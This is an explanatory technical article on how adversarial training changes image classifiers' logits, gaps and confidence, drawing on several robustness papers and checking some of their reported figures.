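# Telling adversarially trained classifiers from standard ones by their logits

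## Logits, adversarial training and four questions about them

An image classifier is a neural network that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes. It computes a score, called a logit, for each class and predicts the class with the largest logit. Pixel changes too slight for a person to notice can make the network predict the wrong class. The most common defence is adversarial training, in which developers alter the training pictures to provoke errors and then train the network on the altered copies.

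In *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*, Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021) found that adversarially trained networks had lower top logits than ordinary ones, and smaller differences between the top logit and the next. Someone who receives a network of unknown origin might therefore use its logits to infer how it was trained. Someone who runs a network might use them to look for pictures that an attacker could easily exploit or has already altered. Evidence that logits work for one of these uses is often poor evidence that they work for another.

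### Scores, probabilities and gaps

Take a classifier with three classes, cat, dog and frog, and a picture for which it computes the logits 4, 2 and 1. Logits can be any real numbers and need not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. With zₖ for the logit of class k, the probability of that class is

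pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

For this picture the exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which sum to 64.7. The probabilities are therefore 84.4% for cat, 11.4% for dog and 4.2% for frog. The network predicts cat, and its confidence is the largest probability, 84.4%. A network's confidence may not match how often it is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the image classifiers of the time were right less often than their confidence implied.

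The logit gap is the largest logit minus the second largest, here 4 − 2 = 2. Computing it doesn't require the correct label. The true-class margin does, because it is the correct class's logit minus the largest of the others. If the picture shows a cat, the margin is also 2. If it shows a dog, the margin is 2 − 4 = −2, and if it shows a frog, 1 − 4 = −3. A negative margin means the picture is misclassified. The logit gap can't reveal this, because it is 2 in all three cases.

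Gap and confidence are related, but neither determines the other. The gap sets the ratio of the top two probabilities, so with a gap of 2, cat is e², or about 7.4, times as probable as dog. Confidence also depends on the remaining classes. With ten classes and a gap of 2, confidence can be anywhere from about 45%, when all nine other classes tie for second place, to about 88%, when all but the top two classes have almost no probability.

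### What shifting and scaling do

Adding 10 to every logit in the example gives 14, 12 and 11 but leaves the probabilities unchanged, because every exponential grows by the same factor, e¹⁰, which cancels in the division. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) uses this property to show that a network's confidence can be adjusted from its probabilities as well as from its logits. *AutoTool* (2025), a paper on tool selection in AI agents, proves the converse as a lemma, that two sets of logits giving the same probabilities can differ only by a constant. Someone who sees only the probabilities can therefore recover the logit gap exactly, as the logarithm of the ratio of the top two, but cannot recover the top logit. The top logit's zero point is to that extent arbitrary, which is a reason to prefer the gap when comparing networks.

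Multiplying the logits, by contrast, changes the confidence. Halving them to 2, 1 and 0.5 lowers it from 84.4% to 62.9%, and doubling them to 8, 4 and 2 raises it to 98.0%. The network predicts cat every time, because multiplying by a positive number cannot change which logit is largest. Practitioners usually describe this scaling by a temperature T, the number they divide all the logits by. Guo and colleagues note that a very high temperature pushes the confidence towards 1/K for K classes, and a temperature near zero pushes it towards 1.

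If a developer divides the weights and biases of a network's last layer by ten, its logits and the gaps between them shrink tenfold, but its prediction stays the same at every input, including any that an attacker has altered. The network is exactly as easy to fool as before, so small logits cannot by themselves make a network robust.

Such rescaling is also routine. Guo and colleagues recommended choosing a temperature after training to match confidence to accuracy, which cut the average gap between them from 4.6% to 0.83% on one 110-layer network. The size of a deployed network's logits may therefore partly result from a step unrelated to attacks. Mattei and Loureiro prove that positive scaling, with or without a common shift, is the only linear transformation of the logits that never changes a prediction.

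### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) frames the search for one as an optimisation problem: find the smallest change that makes the network assign the picture to a chosen wrong class while keeping every pixel within its valid range.

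*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers an explanation of why a tiny change to an image can be enough to change a classifier's output. It starts with a score that is a weighted sum of n pixel values. An attacker who may change each value by at most ε raises the score most by adding ε where the weight is positive and subtracting ε where it is negative. The score then rises by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. Each change is small, but they all raise the score, so the total grows with the number of pixels. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values. With ε at 8/255, the score can rise by about 96 times the average size of a weight. Random noise of the same size changes the score much less because its contributions mostly cancel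 out.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave enough like weighted sums for the same trick to work. Their fast gradient sign method computes how the network's loss, a measure of its error, changes with each pixel, then moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. One network misclassified 89.4% of handwritten digits altered this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The ε was 0.25, which is large for pixel values that range from 0 to 1.

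The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel value. Ordinary digital images store each pixel value as one of 256 levels, so the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 allows a change of up to eight levels in either direction, about 3% of the range. A claim of robustness has no clear meaning without a budget. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) points out that an attacker with a budget above half the range could turn every picture into the same uniform grey.

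### One step of adversarial training

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower the loss, usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives the correct class. For the cat picture it is −ln 0.844, or about 0.17. In terms of logits, the loss for correct class y is

L = ln(1 + Σⱼ exp(zⱼ − z_y)), with the sum over the wrong classes j

so it rises as the wrong classes' logits catch up with the correct one. A standard network is one whose developers minimised the average of this loss over unperturbed pictures. Mądry and colleagues proposed minimising the loss at the worst perturbation within the budget instead:

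minimise over the weights θ the average of [ the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all perturbations δ within the budget ]

The attacker carries out the maximisation inside the brackets, and the developer carries out the minimisation outside them. Nobody can solve the maximisation exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which in effect repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps. On CIFAR-10, with pixel values from 0 to 255 and a budget of 8, one training step runs as follows.

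1. Draw a batch of training pictures with their labels.
2. Add to each pixel value a random number between −8 and 8.
3. Holding the weights fixed, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and move each pixel value by 2 in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a value is now more than 8 away from where it began, bring it back to the limit. This is the projection.
5. Carry out steps 3 and 4 seven times in all.
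6. Holding the altered pictures fixed, compute the gradient of their loss with respect to the weights, still using the original labels, and change the weights slightly to lower it.

A pixel that begins at 100, for instance, may range from 92 to 108. If the random start puts it at 103 and the gradient keeps pointing upwards, it moves to 105, 107 and then 109. The projection cuts 109 back to 108, and the pixel stays there.

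Step 6 treats the perturbation as fixed, although changing the weights would also change the attacker's best choice. Mądry and colleagues justify this with Danskin's theorem, under which the gradient at the true worst perturbation is also a valid direction for the outer problem. They acknowledge that the theorem's assumptions do not strictly hold here, because the loss is not smooth everywhere and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. They rely mostly on the experimental finding that the loss on perturbed pictures fell steadily during training.

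The benefit of training on altered images depends heavily on the choice of perturbation. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained on digits altered by the fast gradient sign method, the error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on digits with random noise of the same size left it at 86.2%. The procedure is also slow, because each weight update requires seven extra gradient computations. In Seguin and colleagues' experiments, a standard ResNet-18 (a common 18-layer image network) took 1.66 hours to train and an adversarially trained one took 18 hours.

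### Four questions that are easy to confuse

| Question | What it is about | A positive answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developers train this network adversarially? | The network's history | A training run that perturbed the inputs, within some budget, to raise the loss |
| How robust is this network? | The network's behaviour over many inputs | A high share of test inputs that survive attack, with the budget and the attacks stated |
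| Is this input vulnerable? | One unmodified input and one network | A perturbation within the budget that changes the predicted class |
| Has someone attacked this input? | The input's history | An original from which someone made this input in order to cause an error |

The usual measure of a network's robustness is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs it still classifies correctly under the strongest attacks tried within the budget. A better attack can only lower this figure, so it is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of unaltered test pictures correctly, 56.1% after the fast gradient sign method, 50.0% after seven steps of PGD and 45.8% after twenty. Researchers now commonly use AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks, so that they can compare figures from different papers.

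Adversarial training does not guarantee robustness. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained only against the fast gradient sign method at a large budget learned to handle that attack but had no resistance to PGD. A network can also gain some robustness without training on perturbed inputs. Seguin and colleagues trained a second network to reproduce an adversarially trained network's logits on clean pictures, and it reached a robust accuracy of 30.4%. Even someone who correctly infers a network's training history from its logits therefore still has to measure its robust accuracy.

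The input margin is the size of the smallest change to an input that alters its predicted class. An input is vulnerable when its margin is no larger than the budget. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) explains that computing the margin exactly is intractable for deep networks. However, any successful attack gives an upper bound on it. One successful attack within the budget therefore proves that an input is vulnerable, while a failed attack may only mean that the attacker did not search well enough.

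Distinguishing vulnerable inputs from the rest requires a network with some robustness. The standard ResNet-18 of Seguin and colleagues classified 94.5% of clean CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly and none after attack, so every picture it had classified correctly was vulnerable. Their adversarially trained version classified 74.0% correctly before attack and 41.5% after, which leaves two sizeable groups to tell apart. The definition of vulnerability does not depend on the correct label, so a picture that the network assigns to the same wrong class under every perturbation within the budget counts against robust accuracy but is not vulnerable.

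A vulnerable input lies close to a boundary between classes, so a small logit gap might identify it. An attacked input can have quite different logits. If the attacker has pushed a picture well past the boundary, it can have a large gap in favour of the wrong class, and a filter that flags small gaps would miss it. For example, Goodfellow and colleagues' network had an average confidence of 97.6% on the attacked digits it misclassified.

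Three of the four questions have yes-or-no answers, and a score that tries to answer them is usually graded by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose a smaller logit gap counts as a stronger sign of vulnerability, and two vulnerable pictures have gaps of 0.3 and 1.5 while two robust ones have gaps of 1.0 and 4.0. Three of the four possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. The AUROC doesn't show where to set the threshold or how many false alarms a given threshold will produce, so Ngnawé and colleagues also report the share of robust inputs that a detector wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the vulnerable ones.

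## Measuring the two logit distributions

A researcher can compare the logits of a standard network and an adversarially trained one by running both on the same images and looking at how the values spread out. The calculation is easy, but a careless choice of networks or images can hide the effect of adversarial training or produce a difference that has another cause.

### Setting up a fair comparison

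1. Train two networks with the same architecture, pictures, schedule and random alterations such as crops and flips. Perturb the training pictures for one network only. Repeat both runs with several random seeds to see how much networks of the same kind differ among themselves.
2. Run both networks on the same unperturbed pictures, none of which either network met in training.
3. For each picture, record the top logit, the logit gap and whether the prediction was right.
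4. Compare the two sets of gaps by their mean, spread, skew and share near zero. Do the same for the mean, spread and skew of the top logits.

A distribution with positive skew has most of its values bunched at the low end and a long tail of high ones. A convenient cut-off for counting gaps as near zero is 1, because below it the top class is less than about 2.7 times as probable as the runner-up. The mean alone is not enough, because an average gap of 3 could come from a network whose gaps all lie near 3 or from one with many gaps near zero and a few above 10.

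When Seguin and colleagues generated logits to train another network, they noticed that an image's logits changed with the other images in its batch and with random cropping or flipping. A tester should therefore turn off random cropping and flipping and fix the batch statistics, as developers normally do when they deploy a network. The tester should also record the logits before any temperature scaling.

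Adversarially trained networks usually make more mistakes on clean pictures than standard ones, and a network tends to be less confident when it is wrong. Some of the difference in average gap could therefore come from the extra mistakes. Recording whether each prediction was right makes it possible to compare the gaps on correctly classified pictures alone, which removes most of this effect.

### What the measurements on small networks found

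Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues made an early comparison in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (2019), using CIFAR-10 and the MNIST handwritten digits. For each dataset they trained a standard network, one trained against a weak two-step PGD attack, and one trained against a stronger attack of seven steps on CIFAR-10 or 40 on MNIST. The correct class's logit was lower in the adversarially trained networks, and lowest in the one trained against the stronger attack. Because the effect grew with the strength of the attack, it is some evidence that the attacks themselves cause the shrinkage. On MNIST they also plotted the gap between the correct class's logit and another class's, which shrank by more than the general fall in the logits could explain.

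Seguin and colleagues measured the top logit and the logit gap directly. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has pictures of the same size in 100 classes. They used three random seeds and trained for 200 epochs, or passes through the training pictures. For the adversarially trained networks, they perturbed the pictures with ten PGD steps of size 2/255, within a budget of 8/255. The other training settings were the same.

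| Dataset | Network | Accuracy on clean pictures | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 94.5% ± 0.20 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarially trained, epoch 40 | 74.0% ± 0.63 | 41.5% ± 0.63 |
| CIFAR-100 | Standard | 76.1% ± 0.58 | 0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarially trained, epoch 40 | 49.1% ± 0.85 | 19.3% ± 0.48 |

The robust accuracies come from the first two attacks in AutoAttack. Seguin and colleagues ran the full set on a few networks and got similar figures.

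On CIFAR-10, the gaps between the adversarially trained network's top two logits were most often near zero, and few exceeded five, at which the top class is about 148 times as probable as the runner-up. The standard network's gaps were much larger and spread almost symmetrically around their mean. The adversarially trained network's top logits also had a low mean and a long upper tail, while the standard network's had a high mean and were nearly symmetric.

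The adversarially trained network's extra mistakes cannot account for a difference this large. It classified 74% of the test pictures correctly, and if its gaps on those pictures had been as large as a standard network's, most of its gaps overall would have been well above five.

On CIFAR-100, the standard network's gaps were still much larger than the adversarially trained network's, but on average they were noticeably smaller than on CIFAR-10, which Seguin and colleagues attribute to the harder task. The top logits were larger on CIFAR-100 for both kinds of network. This is unsurprising, because the top class has to outweigh more of the other classes. If the other logits are all equal, 99% confidence requires the top logit to exceed them by about 6.8 with ten classes and 9.2 with a hundred. A change of dataset can therefore raise a network's top logits while shrinking its gaps, which is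 another reason not to treat the two measures as interchangeable.

These results come from a single small architecture and 32 × 32 pixel images. Seguin and colleagues acknowledged that other architectures, datasets and training methods still needed testing.

### Why training pictures give a different answer

The adversarially trained network in these comparisons was taken from epoch 40 of 200. Seguin and colleagues chose that epoch because networks trained to copy its logits had the best balance of clean and robust accuracy. They also followed both standard and adversarially trained networks to epoch 200, and their results late in training depended on which images they used.

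On the training images, the standard network's gaps soon became large and nearly symmetric, while the adversarially trained network's stayed small and skewed for much of the run. After about epoch 100, the two distributions became very similar. On the test images, the adversarially trained network's gaps stayed small and heavily skewed, and the network stayed robust.

At epoch 100, Seguin and colleagues first divided by ten the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. They suggested a link with an earlier finding that adversarially trained networks overfit after such a cut, learning details of their training pictures that don't carry over to new ones. Once a network classifies a training picture correctly, it can still reduce the loss by widening the gap, and it keeps doing so for pictures it has in effect memorised. A large gap on a training picture may therefore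 reflect how often the network has trained on that picture.

At epoch 40, the adversarially trained network already misclassified more of the test pictures (26.0%) than of its training pictures (19.6%). A researcher who compared fully trained networks on their training pictures could conclude that adversarial training barely changes the logits. Mixing training and test pictures would give an intermediate result that depends on the proportions.

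### Confidence in 71 pairs of networks

*Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) made a much wider comparison, but of confidence instead of logits. It covered 71 adversarially trained networks from the leaderboard of RobustBench, a public collection of classifiers ranked by robust accuracy. Of these, 49 classify images from CIFAR-10, 17 from CIFAR-100 and five from ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The researchers paired each network with a standard one of the same architecture, training the CIFAR partners themselves and using existing networks for ImageNet.

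The standard networks were highly confident whether their predictions were right or wrong, while the adversarially trained ones were generally less confident. Grabinski and colleagues defined over-confidence as the average confidence on wrong predictions, and reported that it was consistently lower in the adversarially trained networks. Many research groups trained these networks with different methods, so the result is unlikely to depend on any one method.

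The pairs were far from perfectly matched. Some of the adversarially trained networks had used extra training data, which the standard networks never did, and the training schedules differed. Several networks also shared a partner, so there were fewer than 71 independent comparisons. In ten of the 49 CIFAR-10 pairs, the standard network was less accurate on clean images. In one of these, the adversarially trained network, a WideResNet-70-16, was 92.2% accurate and its standard partner 87.9%. If over-confidence was lower even in these ten pairs, as "consistently" implies, a loss of clean accuracy cannot fully explain the difference.

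Four CIFAR-10 networks were much less confident than the rest in both right and wrong predictions. Two were adversarially trained and two were standard, and the four used only two designs. One design combines three pretrained ResNet-50 networks. The other, called hypersphere embedding, rescales the network's internal features and the weights of its last layer to a fixed length. If both lengths are 1 and the developer doesn't multiply the logits by a further constant, every logit lies between −1 and 1, and a ten-class network can be at most about 45% confident. An architecture can therefore produce low confidence without adversarial training.

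### A calibration figure that cannot be right

Grabinski and colleagues also reported that the adversarially trained networks were better calibrated, meaning that their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. Their measure was the expected calibration error. In its usual form, it groups predictions by confidence, takes the absolute difference between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages these differences over all predictions:

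ECE = average of |c − a(c)|

Here c is the confidence of a prediction, and a(c) is the share of predictions at that confidence that are correct. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the average error in the paper's table is 0.67 for the standard networks and 0.19 for the adversarially trained ones.

The figure of 0.67 is too large for this definition. Since c and a(c) both lie between 0 and 1, the difference between them can't exceed (1 − c) + (1 − a(c)). Averaging over all predictions gives

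ECE ≤ (1 − average confidence) + (1 − accuracy)

A network that is 95% accurate and 99% confident on average therefore has an error of at most 0.06. The standard CIFAR-10 networks in the study averaged about 92% accuracy. Their average error could reach 0.67 only if their average confidence were about 41% or lower, but the study describes most of them as extremely confident.

Calibration errors reported elsewhere are also far below 0.67. *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration* (2022) gives 2.15% for a standard WideResNet-28-10 with 95.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and 3.75% for a ResNet-50 with 93.1%. The formula in Grabinski and colleagues' paper allows a power p, and a very large p would bring the result close to the error of the worst group. That result could reach 0.67, but it would no longer be an average error.

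The calibration error of 0.19 for the adversarially trained networks is possible. *RobustBench* (2020), the paper that introduced the collection, found that most of the networks trained against this kind of attack had accuracy well above their confidence. If 0.19 is right and standard networks have errors of a few hundredths, the standard networks are better calibrated on clean pictures, the opposite of what the table shows. The finding that adversarially trained networks are less confident does not depend on this calculation, because it comes directly from the softmax outputs.

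Because of underconfidence, the best temperature for most of the networks in *RobustBench* was below one, which enlarges the logits. Standard networks typically need a temperature above one, which shrinks them. Calibrating both kinds of network before release will therefore usually bring their gaps closer together.

### How much the dataset matters

Standard networks make so many predictions with close to 100% confidence that confidence does not distinguish well between them. *ADS-C* (Ullah and Khojasteh, 2026), a study of how to stop outsiders copying a classifier from its outputs, measured the logit gap in three standard networks. The 10th percentile in the table is the value that a tenth of the gaps fall below.

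| Dataset | Classes | Network | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Gaps below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | ResNet-56 | 3.9 | 14.4 | 21.0 | 2.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | ResNet-110 | 0.7 | 5.5 | 15.0 | 13.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | ResNet-50 | 1.1 | 8.3 | 17.0 | 9.4% |

The median gap between the top two logits on CIFAR-10 is 14.4, which makes the top class about 1.8 million times as probable as the runner-up. Confidence is therefore above 99.999% for at least half the images, and a plot of confidence would show them at almost the same point.

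The median gap is 14.4 for the standard CIFAR-10 network but only 5.5 for the standard CIFAR-100 network. Nearly half of the CIFAR-100 network's gaps are below five, a value that few gaps exceeded in Seguin and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Someone who applied a threshold chosen on CIFAR-10 to a CIFAR-100 network could easily mistake the effect of a harder task for that of adversarial training.

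Skew is no more reliable for identifying adversarially trained classifiers. On CIFAR-100, the standard network has the long upper tail that Seguin and colleagues associated with adversarial training, with the 90th percentile 9.5 above the median and the 10th percentile only 4.8 below it. On CIFAR-10, the longer tail is towards small gaps, with the 10th percentile 10.5 below the median and the 90th 6.6 above it.

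The number of classes alone does not explain these differences. Tiny-ImageNet has twice as many classes as CIFAR-100, but its network had the larger median gap. Ullah and Khojasteh attributed this to the quality of the network, which its developers had first trained on the full ImageNet collection. The architecture and pretraining changed along with the dataset, so the three rows are not enough to separate their effects. An unknown network therefore needs a reference group that matches it in dataset, architecture and pretraining.

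### Larger networks and vision transformers

There is less evidence on larger networks, and most of it comes from confidence and related measures. Grabinski and colleagues found less over-confidence in their five adversarially trained ImageNet networks, all ResNets, but warned that five was too few to generalise from. The standard ResNet-50 was also much more accurate on clean images, at 80.4%, compared with 55.6% to 64.0% for its three adversarially trained counterparts.

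*On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, 2024) covers newer designs. It tests 23 networks from RobustBench, eight of them for ImageNet. Those eight include two sizes of Swin, a vision transformer, and two of ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. The paper measures entropy, which is zero when a network puts all its probability on one class and highest when it spreads the probability evenly.

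Ledda and colleagues used a simplified two-class model of training to argue that an adversarially trained network has at least as much entropy as a standard one on every input. With only two classes, higher entropy always means a smaller gap, so their argument predicts the same shrinkage that Seguin and colleagues measured. However, the 23 networks were all adversarially trained, so they mainly show how such networks differ from one another and are a weaker test of how adversarially trained Swin or ConvNeXt networks differ from standard ones.

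The difference may have changed as adversarially trained networks have improved. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) used four such networks on ImageNet, all trained with a budget of 4/255. A ResNet-101 had 71.0% accuracy on clean pictures and 42.2% under AutoAttack. A Swin-L, with more than four times as many parameters, reached 79.7% and 62.3%. Its clean accuracy is close to that of the standard ResNet-50 in Grabinski and colleagues' study. If adversarial training shrinks the gap partly because the network's answers are unreliable under attack, a network that withstands more attacks might keep larger gaps. Testing this would require comparing the gap distributions of a standard and an adversarially trained Swin-L on the same held-out photographs.

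The choice of pictures would matter for these networks too. Reznik and colleagues searched an image generator's outputs for pictures on which two adversarially trained classifiers gave high probabilities to different classes. They collected 1,008 and asked 60 people to choose between the two classes. On the pictures chosen to make it disagree with another classifier, each classifier matched people's choices only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, about as often as guessing would. An adversarially trained network can therefore be confident on unusual pictures even if its average confidence on ordinary photographs is low.

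## Why adversarial training shrinks the logit gap

Adversarial training shrinks the logit gap, even though a large gap looks like protection because an attacker has to close it to change the prediction. Shafahi and colleagues explained this by considering how fast an attacker can close the gap as well as how wide it is.

### The smallest change that flips a class

When a network correctly assigns a picture to class y, the logit of y exceeds the logit of a rival class j by z_y − z_j. The input gradient of a logit, ∇z, lists how fast that logit changes with each pixel value. Shafahi and colleagues' estimate has four steps.

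1. If the attacker adds a small change δ to the picture, z_y changes by about δ · ∇z_y and z_j by about δ · ∇z_j. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results.
2. The lead therefore changes by about δ · g, where g = ∇z_y − ∇z_j.
3. As with any weighted sum of pixel values, the lead falls fastest if the attacker moves every value by the full ε against the sign of g. It then falls by ε × ‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ (the L1 norm) is the sum of the absolute values in g.
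4. The rival overtakes once this fall exceeds the lead. The smallest ε that flips the class is therefore about

ε_L = (z_y − z_j) / ‖∇z_y − ∇z_j‖₁

The numerator is the true-class margin if j is the strongest rival, and the denominator is the gradient gap. With more than two classes, the estimate of the input margin is the smallest ratio over all rivals. The runner-up may not have the smallest ratio, because the third-ranked class may have a larger gradient gap.

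A network can have a high ratio because its logit gap is wide, its gradients are small, or the two gradients point in similar directions. In the last case, an attacker who lowers the correct class's logit also lowers the rival's. Shafahi and colleagues measured all of these on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Adversarial training shrank both the logit gap and the gradient gap, but shrank the gradient gap much more, so the ratio rose. On MNIST the gradients also became slightly better aligned.

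### Why the gap alone is misleading

The numbers in this example are invented. They describe one picture in three networks, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Network | Logit gap | Gradient gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 14 | 2,000 | 0.007 |
| Adversarially trained | 3 | 60 | 0.05 |
| Standard, with all logits multiplied by 3/14 | 3 | 429 | 0.007 |

The usual budget is 8/255 (about 0.031), or 8 of the 256 brightness levels. An attacker can flip the standard network's prediction with a change of less than 2 levels, but needs about 13 to flip that of the adversarially trained network. Its logit gap is less than a quarter as wide, but shrinks 33 times more slowly as the perturbation grows.

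Multiplying the standard network's logits by 3/14 gives it the same gap as the adversarially trained network. The gradients shrink by the same factor, so the ratio of gap to gradient stays at 0.007 and the picture is as vulnerable as before. A gap of 3 is therefore not enough to distinguish the rescaled network from the adversarially trained one.

Liu and Chan (2022), in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness From The Perspective of Effective Margin Regularization*, measured a version of the ratio that they call the effective margin. They divide by the Euclidean length of the gradient difference instead of its L1 norm, so the effective margin estimates the straight-line distance to the boundary. In a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised the average effective margin on test images from 0.30 to 1.09, and accuracy under ten steps of PGD from 0.7% to 32.5%. In a fully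 connected network on MNIST, it raised the effective margin from 1.12 to 2.34, and accuracy under twenty steps of PGD from 24.4% to 92.6%.

Liu and Chan also explain why standard training leaves the ratio low. Once a network classifies a picture correctly, training can reduce the cross-entropy by making all the logits larger, without moving the boundary further from the picture. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, restrains this growth but is a poor substitute for adversarial training. Raising the penalty a hundredfold on the CIFAR-10 network increased the effective margin from 0.23 to 0.41 and robust accuracy from 0.5% to only 4.2%, while clean accuracy fell from 83.0% to 55.8%.

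Some newer training methods correct for the size of the logits. *ExGrad* (2026) divides each picture's true-class margin by the standard deviation of its logits, so that pictures with large logits don't dominate the calculation. This removes the effect of rescaling, but the result is not a distance because it doesn't take the gradients into account.

### How well the estimate predicts real attacks

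Shafahi and colleagues tested the estimate by calculating the share of test images for which ε_L was above the budget. They compared this share, which is the predicted accuracy under attack, with the accuracy after the single-step fast gradient sign method.

| Network | Budget | Predicted | Observed, single step |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 8/255 | 0.0% | 13.33% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 8/255 | 54.97% | 56.22% |
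| MNIST, standard | 0.3 | 0.0% | 7.05% |
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 0.3 | 56.73% | 95.25% |

For the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the prediction is off by little more than one percentage point under a single-step attack. However, twenty steps of PGD reduced the network's accuracy to 45.84%, about nine points below the prediction. The gradients change as the image changes, and an attacker who recomputes them at every step can exploit this. The prediction therefore does not guarantee accuracy under multi-step attacks.

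The standard networks' observed accuracy is higher than predicted, probably because the attack was weak. Under stronger attacks, Seguin and colleagues' standard CIFAR-10 networks classified no images correctly.

The estimate fails for the adversarially trained MNIST network. Shafahi and colleagues called the formula a good ballpark approximation on MNIST, but 56.73% is far from 95.25%. A weak attack cannot explain the difference, because they also list 93.2% accuracy for an adversarially trained MNIST network under forty steps of PGD. The more likely cause is the budget, which is almost ten times the CIFAR-10 budget and takes the picture well beyond the region where a straight-line approximation holds. The formula also ignores the limits on pixel values. Most pixels in an MNIST picture are pure black, so an attacker cannot make them darker, but the formula counts the effect of darkening them.

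*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2017) compared a similar linear prediction with the smallest perturbation that actually succeeded for each MNIST test picture. The two agreed best for pictures that needed only a small perturbation. Comparing picture by picture supports the method more strongly than matching totals would, because totals could agree even if the estimate were wrong for many pictures.

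Recent work still relies on the same two quantities. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) reports smaller input gradients in models trained by reinforcement learning than in those trained by ordinary supervised learning. To analyse multi-step attacks, it also assumes a limit on how fast the margin can change anywhere within the budget (a Lipschitz bound).

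### Why training on attacked pictures keeps gaps small

The ratio explains how a network with a small gap can be robust. Shafahi and colleagues attribute the small gap itself to the cross-entropy loss. During adversarial training, the network gets many perturbed pictures wrong, and the loss is higher when it is more confident in a wrong answer.

A simplified case shows the size of the effect. Suppose there are two classes, and the network has the same logit gap m on every perturbed training picture but is right on only a share p of them. A correct answer costs ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), which is close to zero when m is large. A wrong answer costs ln(1 + eᵐ), which is close to m. The gap with the lowest average loss is

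m = ln(p / (1 − p))

If the network is right 60% of the time, a gap of 0.4 gives the lowest average loss, 0.67, while a gap of 10 would raise the loss to about 4. At 99.9% accuracy the best gap is 6.9, and it grows without limit as accuracy approaches 100%. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) proves the limiting case for ordinary labels, where the loss approaches its lowest value only as the true-class margins go to infinity. If the training target instead gives every class some probability, the best margins are finite. Frequent errors on perturbed pictures have a similar effect.

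This argument concerns gaps on perturbed pictures, whereas researchers usually measure gaps on clean ones. The linear estimate connects them. If a clean picture has true-class margin m and gradient gap G, the worst perturbation leaves a margin of about m − εG. With two classes, the loss at that perturbation is

L = ln(1 + exp(−(m − εG)))

In the invented example, the adversarially trained network keeps a margin of 3 − 1.9 = 1.1 under attack, and its loss is 0.28. The standard network's margin falls to 14 − 62.7 = −48.7, so its loss is 48.7. Multiplying the standard network's logits by 3/14 cuts the loss to 10.4, although the picture is as easy to attack as before. Shrinking the logits almost to zero would cut the loss to 0.69, the same as guessing between two classes. The loss can fall below 0.69 only if the ratio of logit gap to gradient gap is higher than the budget.

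Adversarial training can therefore lower its loss in two ways. It can reduce the gradient gap relative to the logit gap, which makes the network more robust. It can also shrink all the logits together while the network still makes many errors under attack, but this does not improve robustness. A small logit gap may reflect either change.

The cross-entropy argument also fits the large gaps that Seguin and colleagues found on training pictures late in training. A network that has memorised its perturbed training pictures makes few errors on them, so large gaps there no longer raise its loss much. Confirming this would require knowing the network's accuracy on perturbed training pictures at each stage of the run.

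### An earlier explanation from the gaps alone

Two years before Shafahi and colleagues' paper, Cubuk and colleagues argued that the statistics of logit differences largely determine how vulnerable a network is to attack. They measured adversarial error, which is clean accuracy minus accuracy under attack. For small attack budgets ε, this error grew roughly as Aεᴮ, with B between 0.9 and 1.3 for the fast gradient sign method and PGD, so doubling a small budget roughly doubled the error. The pattern held for linear models, thousands of small MNIST networks, large ImageNet networks and adversarially trained networks, and even for a network trained on randomly shuffled labels and attacked on its training images.

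Cubuk and colleagues start with a ratio much like that of Shafahi and colleagues, but replace each picture's sensitivity to attack with the network's average, S. A picture is then vulnerable if its logit gap is below εS, so the adversarial error is approximately the share of gaps below that value. If gaps just above zero are about as common as slightly larger ones, this share grows in proportion to ε. Cubuk and colleagues show that logits drawn independently at random have this property, and find nearly the same pattern in trained networks.

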